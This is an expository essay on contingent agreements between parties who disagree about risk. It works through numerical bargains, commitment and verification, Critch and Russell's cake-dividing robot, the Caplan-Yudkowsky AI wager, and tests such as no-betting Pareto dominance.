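# Agreements between parties who disagree about risk: why they are signed and what makes them hold

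## Agreeing on terms while disagreeing about the danger

Two parties can sign the same agreement while disagreeing about the danger it addresses. One side signs for protection because it expects trouble, while the other expects none and so thinks its promise will demand little of it. Such agreements occur in company sales, lawsuit settlements, environmental and arms control treaties and, more recently, AI companies' pledges about dangerous systems. They can be easy to reach but are harder to keep, because the party that has to act did not expect the event that requires it to.

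### A bargain in numbers

In a hypothetical case, B runs an activity that A fears. A pays B 10 now, and in return B promises to stop the activity if a particular warning sign appears in a public bulletin. A puts the chance of the sign appearing at 60% and B puts it at 5%. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own. Stopping would cost B 100 and, if the sign has appeared, would be worth 150 to A. This agreement is a contingent contract, one whose obligations depend on a future event or measurement. The event that brings an obligation into force, here the published sign, is called the trigger.

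A multiplies 150 by 0.6, gets 90, subtracts the price and expects a gain of 80. B sees a 5% chance of losing 100, which amounts to an expected loss of 5, and so expects to come out 5 ahead. A would have paid anything up to 90, and B would have accepted anything from 5 upwards. In general, if stopping costs B an amount c and is worth v to A, a price t suits both when

p_B × c ≤ t ≤ p_A × v

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B give to the trigger. Other pairs of beliefs give other ranges:

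| A's probability | B's probability | Least B accepts | Most A pays | Is there a price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 5 | 90 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 5% | 60% | 60 | 7.5 | No |

The last row swaps the two beliefs, and no price is acceptable to both parties. A deal is possible only if B, who bears the burden of stopping, doesn't think the trigger much more likely than A does. How much more likely depends on the stakes. Here, stopping is worth 1.5 times as much to A as it costs B, so a price exists as long as B's probability is at most 1.5 times A's. If stopping cost B more than it was worth to A, a price would exist only if B thought the trigger sufficiently less likely than A did.

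The two expected gains, 80 and 5, add up to 85, which is more than the parties can gain together in any outcome. If the sign appears and B stops, A is 140 better off and B is 90 worse off, so their combined gain is 50. If the sign never appears, one party has paid the other 10 and their combined gain is zero. Their forecasts therefore add up to at least 35 more than they can actually gain.

### Gains from differences

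Lax and Sebenius argue that differences of this sort can help people reach a deal. In an article adapted from their book *3-D Negotiation* (2006), they grant that common ground is good but say negotiators overlook the value in their differences. In their example, an entrepreneur and a buyer cannot agree on a price for her company because she expects it to grow fast, while the buyer likes it but doubts its future cash flow. Lax and Sebenius propose an earn-out, which combines a fixed payment now with a second payment that depends on how the company performs. As an invented illustration, suppose the buyer pays 10 million now and another 10 million if the company reaches a target. An entrepreneur who gives the target a 90% chance values the offer at 19 million, while a buyer who gives it a 20% chance expects to pay 12 million. As with A and B, the burden falls on the side that thinks the trigger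 is unlikely.

Lax and Sebenius group differences in priorities with differences in forecasts. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, and a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it valued most. Those terms could satisfy both governments for as long as their priorities lasted, but the earn-out, which rests on different forecasts, has to disappoint one side. Either the company reaches the target and the buyer pays 20 million, or it misses and the seller ends up with 10 million. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, base an objection on this contrast, since tastes cannot be wrong but a trade on incompatible beliefs may mean that at least one trader is mistaken. Some theorists also doubt that rational people who know each other's opinions should keep disagreeing.

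Lax and Sebenius say that an earn-out also needs adequate incentives and monitoring, and Leonard and Zeckhauser (1985), in *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts*, show how demanding that is. They describe a young artist they knew, whom a mail-order company asked to design china for a percentage of sales. The percentage would have rewarded good work, but it also suggested that the company feared it would sell only a few sets. She asked for a fixed fee and got one, which moved the sales risk to the company and removed her direct incentive to spend extra time on the designs. A single contract has to divide the gains, reveal what each side privately thinks, motivate effort and spread risk, and terms that serve one of these purposes often damage another.

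A and B would have the same problem. B gains by sounding more worried than it is, because worry raises the lowest price it can claim to need, and A gains by sounding calmer than it is. Leonard and Zeckhauser add that a contract tailored closely to one set of conditions can fail badly when those conditions shift a little, which may be one reason people stay with simple, familiar forms.

### After the sign appears

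Suppose the sign now appears. B already has its 10 and would lose 100 by stopping. Its earlier estimate of a 5% chance no longer matters, and neither does the 10, since B keeps it whether or not it stops. B will stop only if it would lose at least 100 in some other way by continuing. Even if the terms require B to return the 10 after a breach, B is still 90 better off continuing.

The conditions for signing an agreement therefore differ from the conditions for keeping it. The participation constraint is that a party, by its own beliefs at signing, expects to do better with the agreement than without it. *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*, a *Harvard Business Review* article of April 2001, expresses this as the requirement that each side do better than its BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. B's participation constraint is 10 ≥ 0.05 × 100. The compliance constraint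 is that, when performance falls due, a party does better by keeping its promise than by breaking it. For B, this means that a breach must cost at least 100. B's belief at signing enters only the participation constraint, so optimism makes B more willing to sign but does not give it a reason to stop when performance falls due.

A may see all of this and sign anyway. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will comply once the sign has appeared. At a price of 10, A expects to gain 0.6 × q × 150 − 10, or 90q − 10, which is positive whenever q is above 1/9. At a price of 45, q would have to be at least 1/2 for A to sign. Since A may sign at the lower price even if it thinks B probably won't comply, its signature is poor evidence that it trusts B.

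A could avoid having to trust B by paying only when B stops. An offer of 110 on that day gives B a reason to stop whatever either of them used to believe, provided that B trusts A to pay. But A's expected gain drops to 0.6 × 40, or 24, and the cheap promise is worth more to A than that if A thinks B is more than about 38% likely to comply. The disagreement does harm because B's scepticism makes the promise cheap, so A is tempted to accept terms with no enforcement.

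### Binding the burdened party

A commitment device is any arrangement that penalizes breaking a later promise or makes breaking it impossible. The classic account, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), starts from the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

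Commitment used in this way would determine where the price of B's promise falls between 5 and 90. Dutta (2024) formalized the idea in a model where a player who concedes incurs a penalty. The players either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and one of them concedes after a delay. As the penalty grows without limit, the outcomes that survive renegotiation converge on one efficient division, the Kalai solution, which splits the gains in a fixed proportion.

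Making B stop requires something different, which Schelling calls a promise, a commitment to the other party in the bargain. He holds that parties need one wherever an agreement "leaves any incentive to cheat". A promise can be hard to give. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly swear silence, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. Schelling says that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued looks like a liability once a suit arrives, but that without it nobody would have lent the company money or signed a contract with it.

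The simplest way to hold B to the agreement is a deposit or penalty. B could place 100 or more with a bank, which keeps the money if the sign appears and B carries on. B's optimism helps A here. B expects a burden of 5 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000, because it thinks the sign is unlikely to appear and would do at least as well by stopping if it did. A should therefore ask for a heavy penalty at signing. A refusal is informative but ambiguous. B may think the sign likelier than it admits or plan to break its word, but it may also just dislike locking up money or fear that somebody will impose the penalty by mistake. A penalty that exists only on paper doesn't deter a party with nothing to lose. Schelling's example is a contractor without assets in a country that does not imprison debtors.

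Reputation can take the place of money. Schelling notes that this requires publicity, because an audience has to know what a party promised and what it did. The party must also have other dealings it cares about. A union that bargains with many employers can stake its reputation on one negotiation in a way that an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot.

Parties can also retaliate by withholding future cooperation. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even though no court or higher authority compels it to. Schelling traces many such agreements to later opportunities that cheating would destroy. He imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they split the gift into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment,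 and each can stop as soon as the other does. This works only while both have something left to withhold. In the bargain between A and B, A has already paid everything it owes. Small steps would help A only if it spread its payments over the period in which B winds down, and if those payments, together with whatever else B would forfeit, were worth at least as much to B as what it gives up at each step.

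Irreversible steps are the strongest device, because once they are taken neither side has to trust the other. Schelling suggests that two countries which want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, and that firms which agree to stay out of each other's markets may have to redesign their products so that the products no longer suit those markets. But an irreversible stop today would cost B 100 for certain, and A, who sees a 40% chance that no sign ever comes, would pay at most 90 for it. A fully irreversible step removes the contingency that made the bargain possible. A partly irreversible step might still work, such as B dismantling some equipment that it could replace only slowly.

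### What verification must establish

All of these devices except the irreversible step depend on verification, the means by which a party learns whether the others comply or whether a trigger has been met. In this bargain, verification has to establish whether the sign appeared and whether B then stopped.

A trigger works best when both sides can see it and the burdened party cannot influence it. In the invented case, both sides can easily check whether the sign has appeared because it would be printed in a public bulletin. But if B edits the bulletin, B can avoid a loss of 100 by leaving the sign out. The china contract held a similar danger, since a royalty would have given the company some reason to market the designs less than it could.

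It may be harder to see whether B stopped. Schelling lists promises that outsiders cannot check, such as a vote sold in a secret election and a government's commitment to stimulate exports "as much as possible". He suggests writing the bargain in terms of something observable, even when that is not what the parties care about. For example, the briber pays if the candidate wins, and an employer treats a specified loss of inventory as evidence of theft. Such limits are arbitrary, and they leave room for evasion because B can stop whatever A measures and continue the rest.

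Vagueness is worse. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's allotment included a reward or a deduction, and Schelling reports that the scheme "suffered from implausibility". Poor detection also weakens a penalty. If A would notice only half of B's breaches, a penalty of 100 deters B only as much as a certain penalty of 50, so A has to ask for 200 to get the effect of 100. Models of inspection develop this calculation at length.

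### Changing the terms and leaving

Renegotiation, which means changing or dissolving the terms by consent after signing, can save a bargain or make it worthless. Suppose the sign appears and no penalty backs B's promise to stop. B can announce that it will carry on unless A pays again. By now both know that the sign has appeared. Stopping costs B 100 and is worth 150 to A, so any new payment between those figures suits both. B probably does stop, but A has paid twice for the same thing, and its initial payment of 10 bought nothing. A penalty well above 100 prevents this, because carrying on would then cost B more than stopping.

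Who collects the penalty also matters. If A collects it, A can waive it, which is sometimes sensible. For example, if the penalty is 300 and stopping turns out to cost B 200 instead of 100, both gain when B pays A between 150 and 200 for its release. Release is harder if an outsider collects, but Schelling warns that it is still possible. In his house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. He suggests betting with many people at once, so that gathering them all costs too much, and he imagines firms whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

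Withdrawal does more harm because it needs no consent. If B can leave at any time at no cost, it should leave the day after A pays, because staying carries an expected loss of 5. That loss grows if B comes to think the sign is more likely, and at even odds B would pay up to 50 to leave. Leaving must therefore cost B more than the loss it currently expects from staying, or take effect slowly enough for the sign to appear first.

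### Three forms of agreement

A and B disagree about a forecast, and their terms turn the disagreement into a price. Agreements between parties who disagree can take three forms. In the first, which A and B use, the terms are conditional, and each side expects events to follow its own forecast. In the second, everyone has the same duties from the start but accepts them for different reasons. In the third, the parties share only a text, which each side interprets in its own way. Real agreements can combine these forms.

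The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard account of how people accept the same duties for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he asked how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. He answered that they often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", settling on a particular outcome and a modest rationale for it while leaving deeper principles open. People may want the law to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because the species keep an ecosystem stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They may agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to a certain driver, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more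 particular. The philosopher John Rawls was more interested in the reverse case, in which people who disagree on particulars agree on something more abstract.

Sunstein thinks judges have good reasons to stop short of theory. They have many cases and little time, they sit in groups whose members think differently, and they show respect by leaving each other's deepest convictions alone. He writes about disagreement over principles, so applying the idea to disagreement about risk takes an extra step. Suppose two neighbours agree to keep fuel away from their common fence, one because she fears a fire and the other because he owns no fuel and likes a tidy yard. Their duty applies from the start, so they need no trigger and neither has to lose a bet first. But each complies for a private reason, and those reasons can stop applying at different times. If he buys a generator and needs to store fuel,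 keeping the agreement becomes a burden for him, even though the risk of fire hasn't changed. The compliance constraint then applies to him as it does to B.

The third form, a shared text with separate readings, is close to another of Sunstein's categories, agreement on an abstract formulation. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separates this from agreement on particular practices and regards it as crucial to making constitutions. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Eastern European countries adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions whose content was bound to cause disputes. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving people who had taken no part in the agreement to specify what those terms required. Courts can fill the gaps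 in a constitution over decades, but a bargain about a danger may have no such body, and the parties may discover what they disagreed about only when somebody has to act.

In *Negotiating the Spirit of the Deal*, Lax and Sebenius describe a joint venture between a national hospital organisation and a regional health care provider, which owned neighbouring hospitals that competed for doctors and patients and duplicated each other's facilities. The partners signed enthusiastically, appointed managers to run both hospitals and rewarded them for maximising the venture's profits. The national chain, which had no other hospital in the region, worried that the venture might fail and leave it with a reduced hospital that could not compete, so it refused to close duplicate departments. The regional provider saw the venture as an extension of its own network and tried to make the whole network efficient,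 which conflicted with the managers' incentive to maximise the venture's separate profits. The venture dissolved. One of the two misreadings that Lax and Sebenius report was essentially a disagreement about risk, because the national chain was guarding against a failure that its partner had not planned for. They believe that a smaller agreement, limited to buying medical practices and building shared feeder facilities, might have worked. They name neither organisation, so outsiders cannot check the story.

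Ambiguous wording also weakens any commitment attached to an agreement. Schelling observes that one can undo an opponent's commitment by showing that a word such as "productivity" has several meanings, so that his audience can no longer tell whether he kept it. Ambiguity weakens a penalty for breach in the same way, because B can always claim that its reading was right, and somebody then has to decide. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025), a study of such dispute systems, points out that the deciding body may favour one side, perhaps the richer litigant or the larger country. This bias can affect decisions only where the text gives no clear guidance. The parties learn of it case by case, as one side wins more often, and a party may leave the agreement once it knows whom the system favours.

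## A shared cake and a duel: bets inside agreements

A and B turned their disagreement about a warning sign into a price. People who disagree can also write their forecasts into a joint plan so that it favours whoever predicts better. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how far such a plan should go for machines that serve several owners at once, but they also see implications for contracts, treaties and joint ventures.

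### Dividing the cake

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and they own a robot that will divide it. The robot can give the whole cake to one of them or half to each. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

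If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20 for certain. Suppose they tell it instead to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever eats it, so Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this instruction, although it produces 30 in total instead of 40. They have bet the cake on its colour, which now matters because it settles the bet.

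The bet is attractive only because they disagree so strongly. If each gave probability p to a different colour, each would expect 30p from the bet, which is more than the 20 from splitting only when p is above two thirds. At 60% each, they would do better to split.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

Critch and Russell call Alice and Bob the principals, the people for whom the robot acts. A policy for the robot is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, with each judging by his or her own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when everyone shares the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. For example, the robot might give Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight and keep those weights whatever it saw.

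Fixed weights cannot produce the bet, which lets Alice and Bob each expect 27. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and in between the robot splits it. None of these scores depends on the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two actions tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then one of them can never expect more than 20.

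Critch and Russell's theorem replaces the fixed weights with moving ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of initial weights, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B]

Here w_A is Alice's initial weight, and P_A(observations) is the probability her original beliefs gave to what the robot has observed, given its actions so far. E_A[U_A] is the utility she would expect from the action after updating her own beliefs on those observations. Bob's terms are defined the same way. Each principal's influence is therefore their initial weight multiplied by how well their beliefs predicted the observations.

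The cake shows where the extra factor comes from. With initial weights of one half, the robot's policy should maximise half of Alice's expected utility plus half of Bob's, judged before the cake arrives. Alice's expectation counts what she gets from a red cake at 0.9, and Bob's counts what he gets from a red cake at only 0.1. Collecting everything that concerns a red cake gives 0.45 times Alice's utility plus 0.05 times Bob's. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the cake is red, the robot's options then score as follows:

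| Action on seeing a red cake | Fixed equal weights | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The weights keep changing as evidence arrives. Suppose a second cake comes the next day and, whatever colour the first one was, Alice again gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives green 90%. If both cakes are red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.81 to 0.01, and she gets both cakes. If the first is red and the second green, the weights are equal again at 0.09 each, so the robot splits the second cake. Under this rule, each of them expects 27.9 from the second cake, slightly more than the 27 they would expect from a fresh bet on it.

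If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their predictions would be equally good whatever the robot saw, so the extra factors would cancel and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights. When they disagree, the robot gives more weight to the better forecaster's wishes as well as to their predictions. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, admits that this is "a little counterintuitive". But if the principals refuse such a rule, they forgo a bet that both would have liked.

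Many different bargains are Pareto-optimal. Critch points out that even a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob entirely qualifies, so the initial weights have to satisfy both participation constraints. He also warns that the principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and the cake example shows why. Suppose Alice falsely says that red has a 50% chance, while the initial weights stay equal. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.05, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. She then has just over a third of the total weight, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 29, while Bob, by his, expects 18, which is less than he would expect from a plain split.

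Another difficulty arises once the robot has seen the colour. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would be better off seizing half of it. Without a way to commit the parties, the rule that made them both keenest to sign also gives the loser the strongest reason to back out. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which settle bets openly might lead to more successful negotiations, but only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Their theorem assumes that the robot carries out its policy to the end, which makes it in effect a perfect commitment device. They leave the case of principals who keep some control over the robot to later work.

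### What a willing partner may know

Alice might wonder why Bob is so confident. Perhaps he has seen the baker's order book. If so, his willingness to bet on green is evidence for green, and she should change her mind before signing. Two theorems turn this worry into a general objection to agreements that rest on disagreement.

Both depend on a common prior, the assumption that people's beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the reasoning to markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders share a prior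 and have already made every trade worth making without new information, private information alone cannot lead to another trade that everyone is known to want, because each trader would ask what the other had learned.

To see the effect, suppose that in a variant of the opening bargain A and B both put the chance of the sign at 60%, and B then runs a private test on its own equipment. The test comes back clean 5% of the time if the sign is coming and 95% of the time if it is not. After a clean result, B's estimate falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38), or about 7.3%, and B will accept 10 for its promise. After a bad result, its estimate rises to about 97%, and B will refuse. A has not seen the result but can infer it from B's acceptance, so A should cut its own estimate to 7.3% as well. A's expected gain then drops from 80 to about 1. If stopping were worth only 50 to A, the promise would now be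 worth less than 4, which is below the price of 10, and A should withdraw the offer.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example in which two people each learn so much from the other's stated belief that both reverse their own. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Each person privately draws a ball, puts it back, and then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball expects the other to have drawn a black one and so says "odd". If both say "odd", each learns that the other also drew white, and both conclude that the total is two, which is certainly even.

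Aumann's theorem therefore implies that Alice and Bob do not share a prior if they know each other's beliefs in this full sense and still disagree. Critch and Russell accept this, and call their common-knowledge assumption critical because it means that each principal has already heard the other's view and does not wish to revise any further. If one side has seen things that the other has not, Critch expects them to trade information first, and suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in return for what Bob knows.

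Whether reasonable people can disagree in this lasting way depends on where priors come from. Stephen Morris argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality alone does not require people to share a prior. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar case from practice in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They note that nobody can determine the chance of a war in the Middle East next year as one can the chance of a head in three tosses of a fair coin, and that predictions about climate change vary despite a great deal of solid science. In their view, people are like statisticians who look at the same data with different starting assumptions or different models, some of them wrong. They also take the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that beliefs do differ, in spite of the no-trade theorem.

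That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, since people also trade because they need cash, want to spread risks or overrate their own judgement. Gilboa and colleagues ask whether someone who knows that his probabilities are unreliable should think harder about trusting them, and they answer "Perhaps so." The theorems are still useful as a warning to check where a disagreement comes from. If B has tested its own equipment, A can learn something from B's low price, but A learns little from it if both have read the same studies and weigh them differently.

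### A wager on the end of the world

Critch illustrates a bet inside a policy by supposing that Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure they won't. The machine could give Alice's wishes more weight if they come and Bob's more weight if they don't. This is a flawed way to bet on a catastrophe, because the machine may be able to do little for Alice once the Horsemen have arrived.

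Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round the problem in a 2017 bet by having one side pay in advance. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks it is likely to destroy humanity. Caplan, an economist who is sceptical of this, paid him $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. An ordinary bet, in which the loser pays afterwards, would have been worthless to Yudkowsky, because if he won, nobody would be left to pay him or to spend the money.

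The wager works like a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Caplan's money doubles over about thirteen years if he is right, a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky valued future money as highly as present money, he would need to put the chance of doom above 50% to expect a gain. If he discounted future money at 2% a year, the threshold would fall to about 35%, so the two-to-one terms are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they seem.

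Because Caplan paid in advance, only Yudkowsky still has to comply. He has to pay in circumstances he thought unlikely, just as B has to stop when a sign appears that it did not expect. A deposit would not help much, because someone who expects the world to end wants to spend the money while he can, and locking up $200 to receive $100 would leave him with less to spend. The two men's reputations are probably enough to secure a debt this small. A wager for most of a person's wealth would need other security, which would defeat the purpose of the wager.

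The wager also does nothing to prevent the event. A's bargain avoids both difficulties because its trigger is a warning sign, which comes early enough for B to stop and for A to benefit. An agreement triggered by the catastrophe itself would take effect too late to protect anyone.

### The duel

The bets so far have looked like gains for both sides, but *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes one that looks worse. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, and either could still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning.

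The winner of the duel gains 1 and the loser loses 5. A man who thinks he has an 85% chance of winning therefore expects to gain 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and the break-even chance is 5/6, or about 83%. Both men put their chances at 85% or higher, so both prefer to fight. Their estimates add up to at least 170%, although their actual chances must add up to 100%. Whoever wins, they lose 4 between them. If they agreed that each had an even chance, each would expect to lose 2 and they would go home.

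Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. By that principle, the duel is an improvement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler reject this inference because the two men want opposite results and agree to fight only because they also hold opposite beliefs. They argue that nobody else should cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, though they don't argue against the duel itself.

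They propose to apply the principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its beliefs a weighted sum of their beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, had shown that a society that respects every unanimous preference cannot in general combine differing beliefs and values consistently unless one person dictates some of them. The narrower principle avoids this problem because it does not apply to cases like the duel.

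### Agreement for opposite reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin calls a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity." He wrote his paper on it in 1997, nearly two decades before a journal published it. In the kind that matters most for agreements about risk, people's differences in beliefs offset their differences in values.

Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge between a poor country, with old crafts and a quiet way of life, and its rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will build it as soon as the people agree. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and welcomes the bridge because it expects an influx of goods and people from across the river. The other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience, because it thinks the country is too small to interest foreign businessmen.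 Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin holds that the organisation should give their agreement no weight in deciding whether to pay for it.

He argues that an outside observer who endorses a choice needs reasons for it. The mere fact that people prefer something is not a reason, because they may have overlooked consequences or may be expressing only their tastes. If the observer is to respect individuals and bring in no views of his own, he can take his reasons only from theirs. In the bridge case their reasons contradict each other, and he has no principle for choosing between them. He therefore has no ground for supporting or opposing the bridge until he decides for himself which group is right.

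Someone who thinks a preference deserves respect in itself will reject the second step. Mongin's conclusion is also in some tension with Sunstein's praise for agreements whose parties leave their deeper reasons open, but Sunstein is concerned with judges who need a decision they can all accept, while Mongin is concerned with an observer who wants to know whether the decision is good.

Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks its benefit is worth the cost. He calls this unanimity spurious too. His case is weaker here, because both groups will get what they expected, whereas in the original story one group is bound to be disappointed.

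### A test for bets

Gilboa and colleagues object to trades based on incompatible beliefs, so they need a way to distinguish these from trades based on different tastes. They note in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that the mathematics alone does not do this. Suppose one person prefers apples, another prefers bananas, and they swap. Now suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar each on it. With suitable numbers, the same equations describe the swap and the bet.

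Under their no-betting Pareto test, everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and they must also all prefer it under some single shared probability. Nobody has to actually believe that probability. The oil bet fails the second condition because Ann gains only if the chance is above one half and Bill gains only if it is below.

A deal to fund a start-up can suit both parties without depending on their disagreement about its chances. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't dare risk her own money. Barry, an investor who puts it at only 30%, provides the million in return for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses his $1 million if it fails, so the deal suits him at any probability above about 18%. Agnes risks nothing and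 gains at any probability above zero. They could agree on 50% and still sign, which shows that the deal spreads a risk that someone had to carry.

Pure bets always fail because no shared belief can make everyone expect to gain. If people start from secure positions and only move money among themselves, their gains and losses cancel in every outcome, so their expected gains also cancel under any shared belief. People who dislike risk will bet only if their expected gain is positive, and that cannot be true for all of them.

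Alice and Bob's contract also fails the no-betting test when the alternative is to split the cake. Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third, so no single probability makes the contract better for both. Critch and Russell's theorem therefore supports the kind of arrangement that the test excludes. The theorem describes what the two would choose by their own judgment, while the test concerns whether anyone else should count that choice as an improvement.

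### The opening bargain as a bet

The opening bargain can be of either kind. Suppose first that stopping is worth only 50 to A but still costs B 100. At a price of 10, A expects to gain 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 and B still expects to gain 5, so both sign. If they shared a probability p, A would gain only if 50p were more than 10, so p would have to be above 20%. B would gain only if 100p were less than 10, so p would have to be below 10%. No shared probability supports the deal, and changing the price would not help, because it would have to be both below 50p and above 100p.

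When the sign appears, B must give up 100 to provide A with a benefit of 50. Both gain if B instead pays A between 50 and 100 to be released from the promise. If B pays 75, for instance, it ends up 65 worse off than if it had never signed, A ends up 65 better off, and the activity continues. The promise to stop has turned out to be an indirect money bet on whether the sign would appear. If the two could not renegotiate and B kept its word, they would lose a combined 50.

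With stopping worth 150 to A, as in the original version, A gains at any shared probability above 10/150, or about 6.7%, and B still gains below 10%, so both gain if they agree on a probability between the two. A higher price moves the range up. At a price of 45, both would gain if they agreed on anything between 30% and 45%. Because stopping is worth more than it costs, the parties can gain without disagreeing. Their disagreement affects how they divide the gain and how eagerly they sign.

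This calculation used the price and the two parties' stakes, but not their actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because an outsider can rarely observe beliefs. They imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal to produce a single probability under which none of them loses.

A bargain about a danger may also affect people who did not sign it. Suppose neighbours would gain 80 if B stopped, on top of the 50 that A gains. Stopping is then worth 130, more than it costs, but the deal between A and B at 10 still fails because A and B still need incompatible probabilities. If B later buys its release from A, the neighbours lose their protection and receive nothing. The remedy is for the neighbours to join the bargain and pay part of a higher price. The result of the test therefore depends on both whether stopping is worthwhile and how the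 parties share the cost.

### Other tests

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) sets out a stricter standard, the unanimity criterion, under which every party must gain by every party's beliefs. The paper compares two parents. A mother whose two children want to trade with each other applies the no-betting test by asking them for one consistent story that would explain why both gain. A father whose daughter wants to trade with a stranger asks whether the stranger also gains by the daughter's beliefs. If the stranger doesn't, the daughter is taking advantage of the stranger's mistake.

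The two standards give different results in a variation on the start-up example. Ada must work sixteen hours a day for three years for her company to succeed. She puts the chance of success at 90%, and her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would sign if they both believed the chance was 90%. But Babbage may think Ada is ruining three years of her life for too small a chance, and that he would tell his own daughter not to do it.

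Even the better version of the opening bargain fails this standard. By A's estimate of 60%, B is selling for 10 a promise that will cost it 60 on average. By B's estimate of 5%, A is paying 10 for something worth 7.5. Each thinks the other is making a mistake. No price would meet the standard, because B would have to receive at least 60 to avoid a loss by A's beliefs, and A could pay at most 7.5 to avoid one by B's. The unanimity criterion would rule out many useful agreements between parties who differ widely about a danger, including some they would have made even if they had agreed about it.

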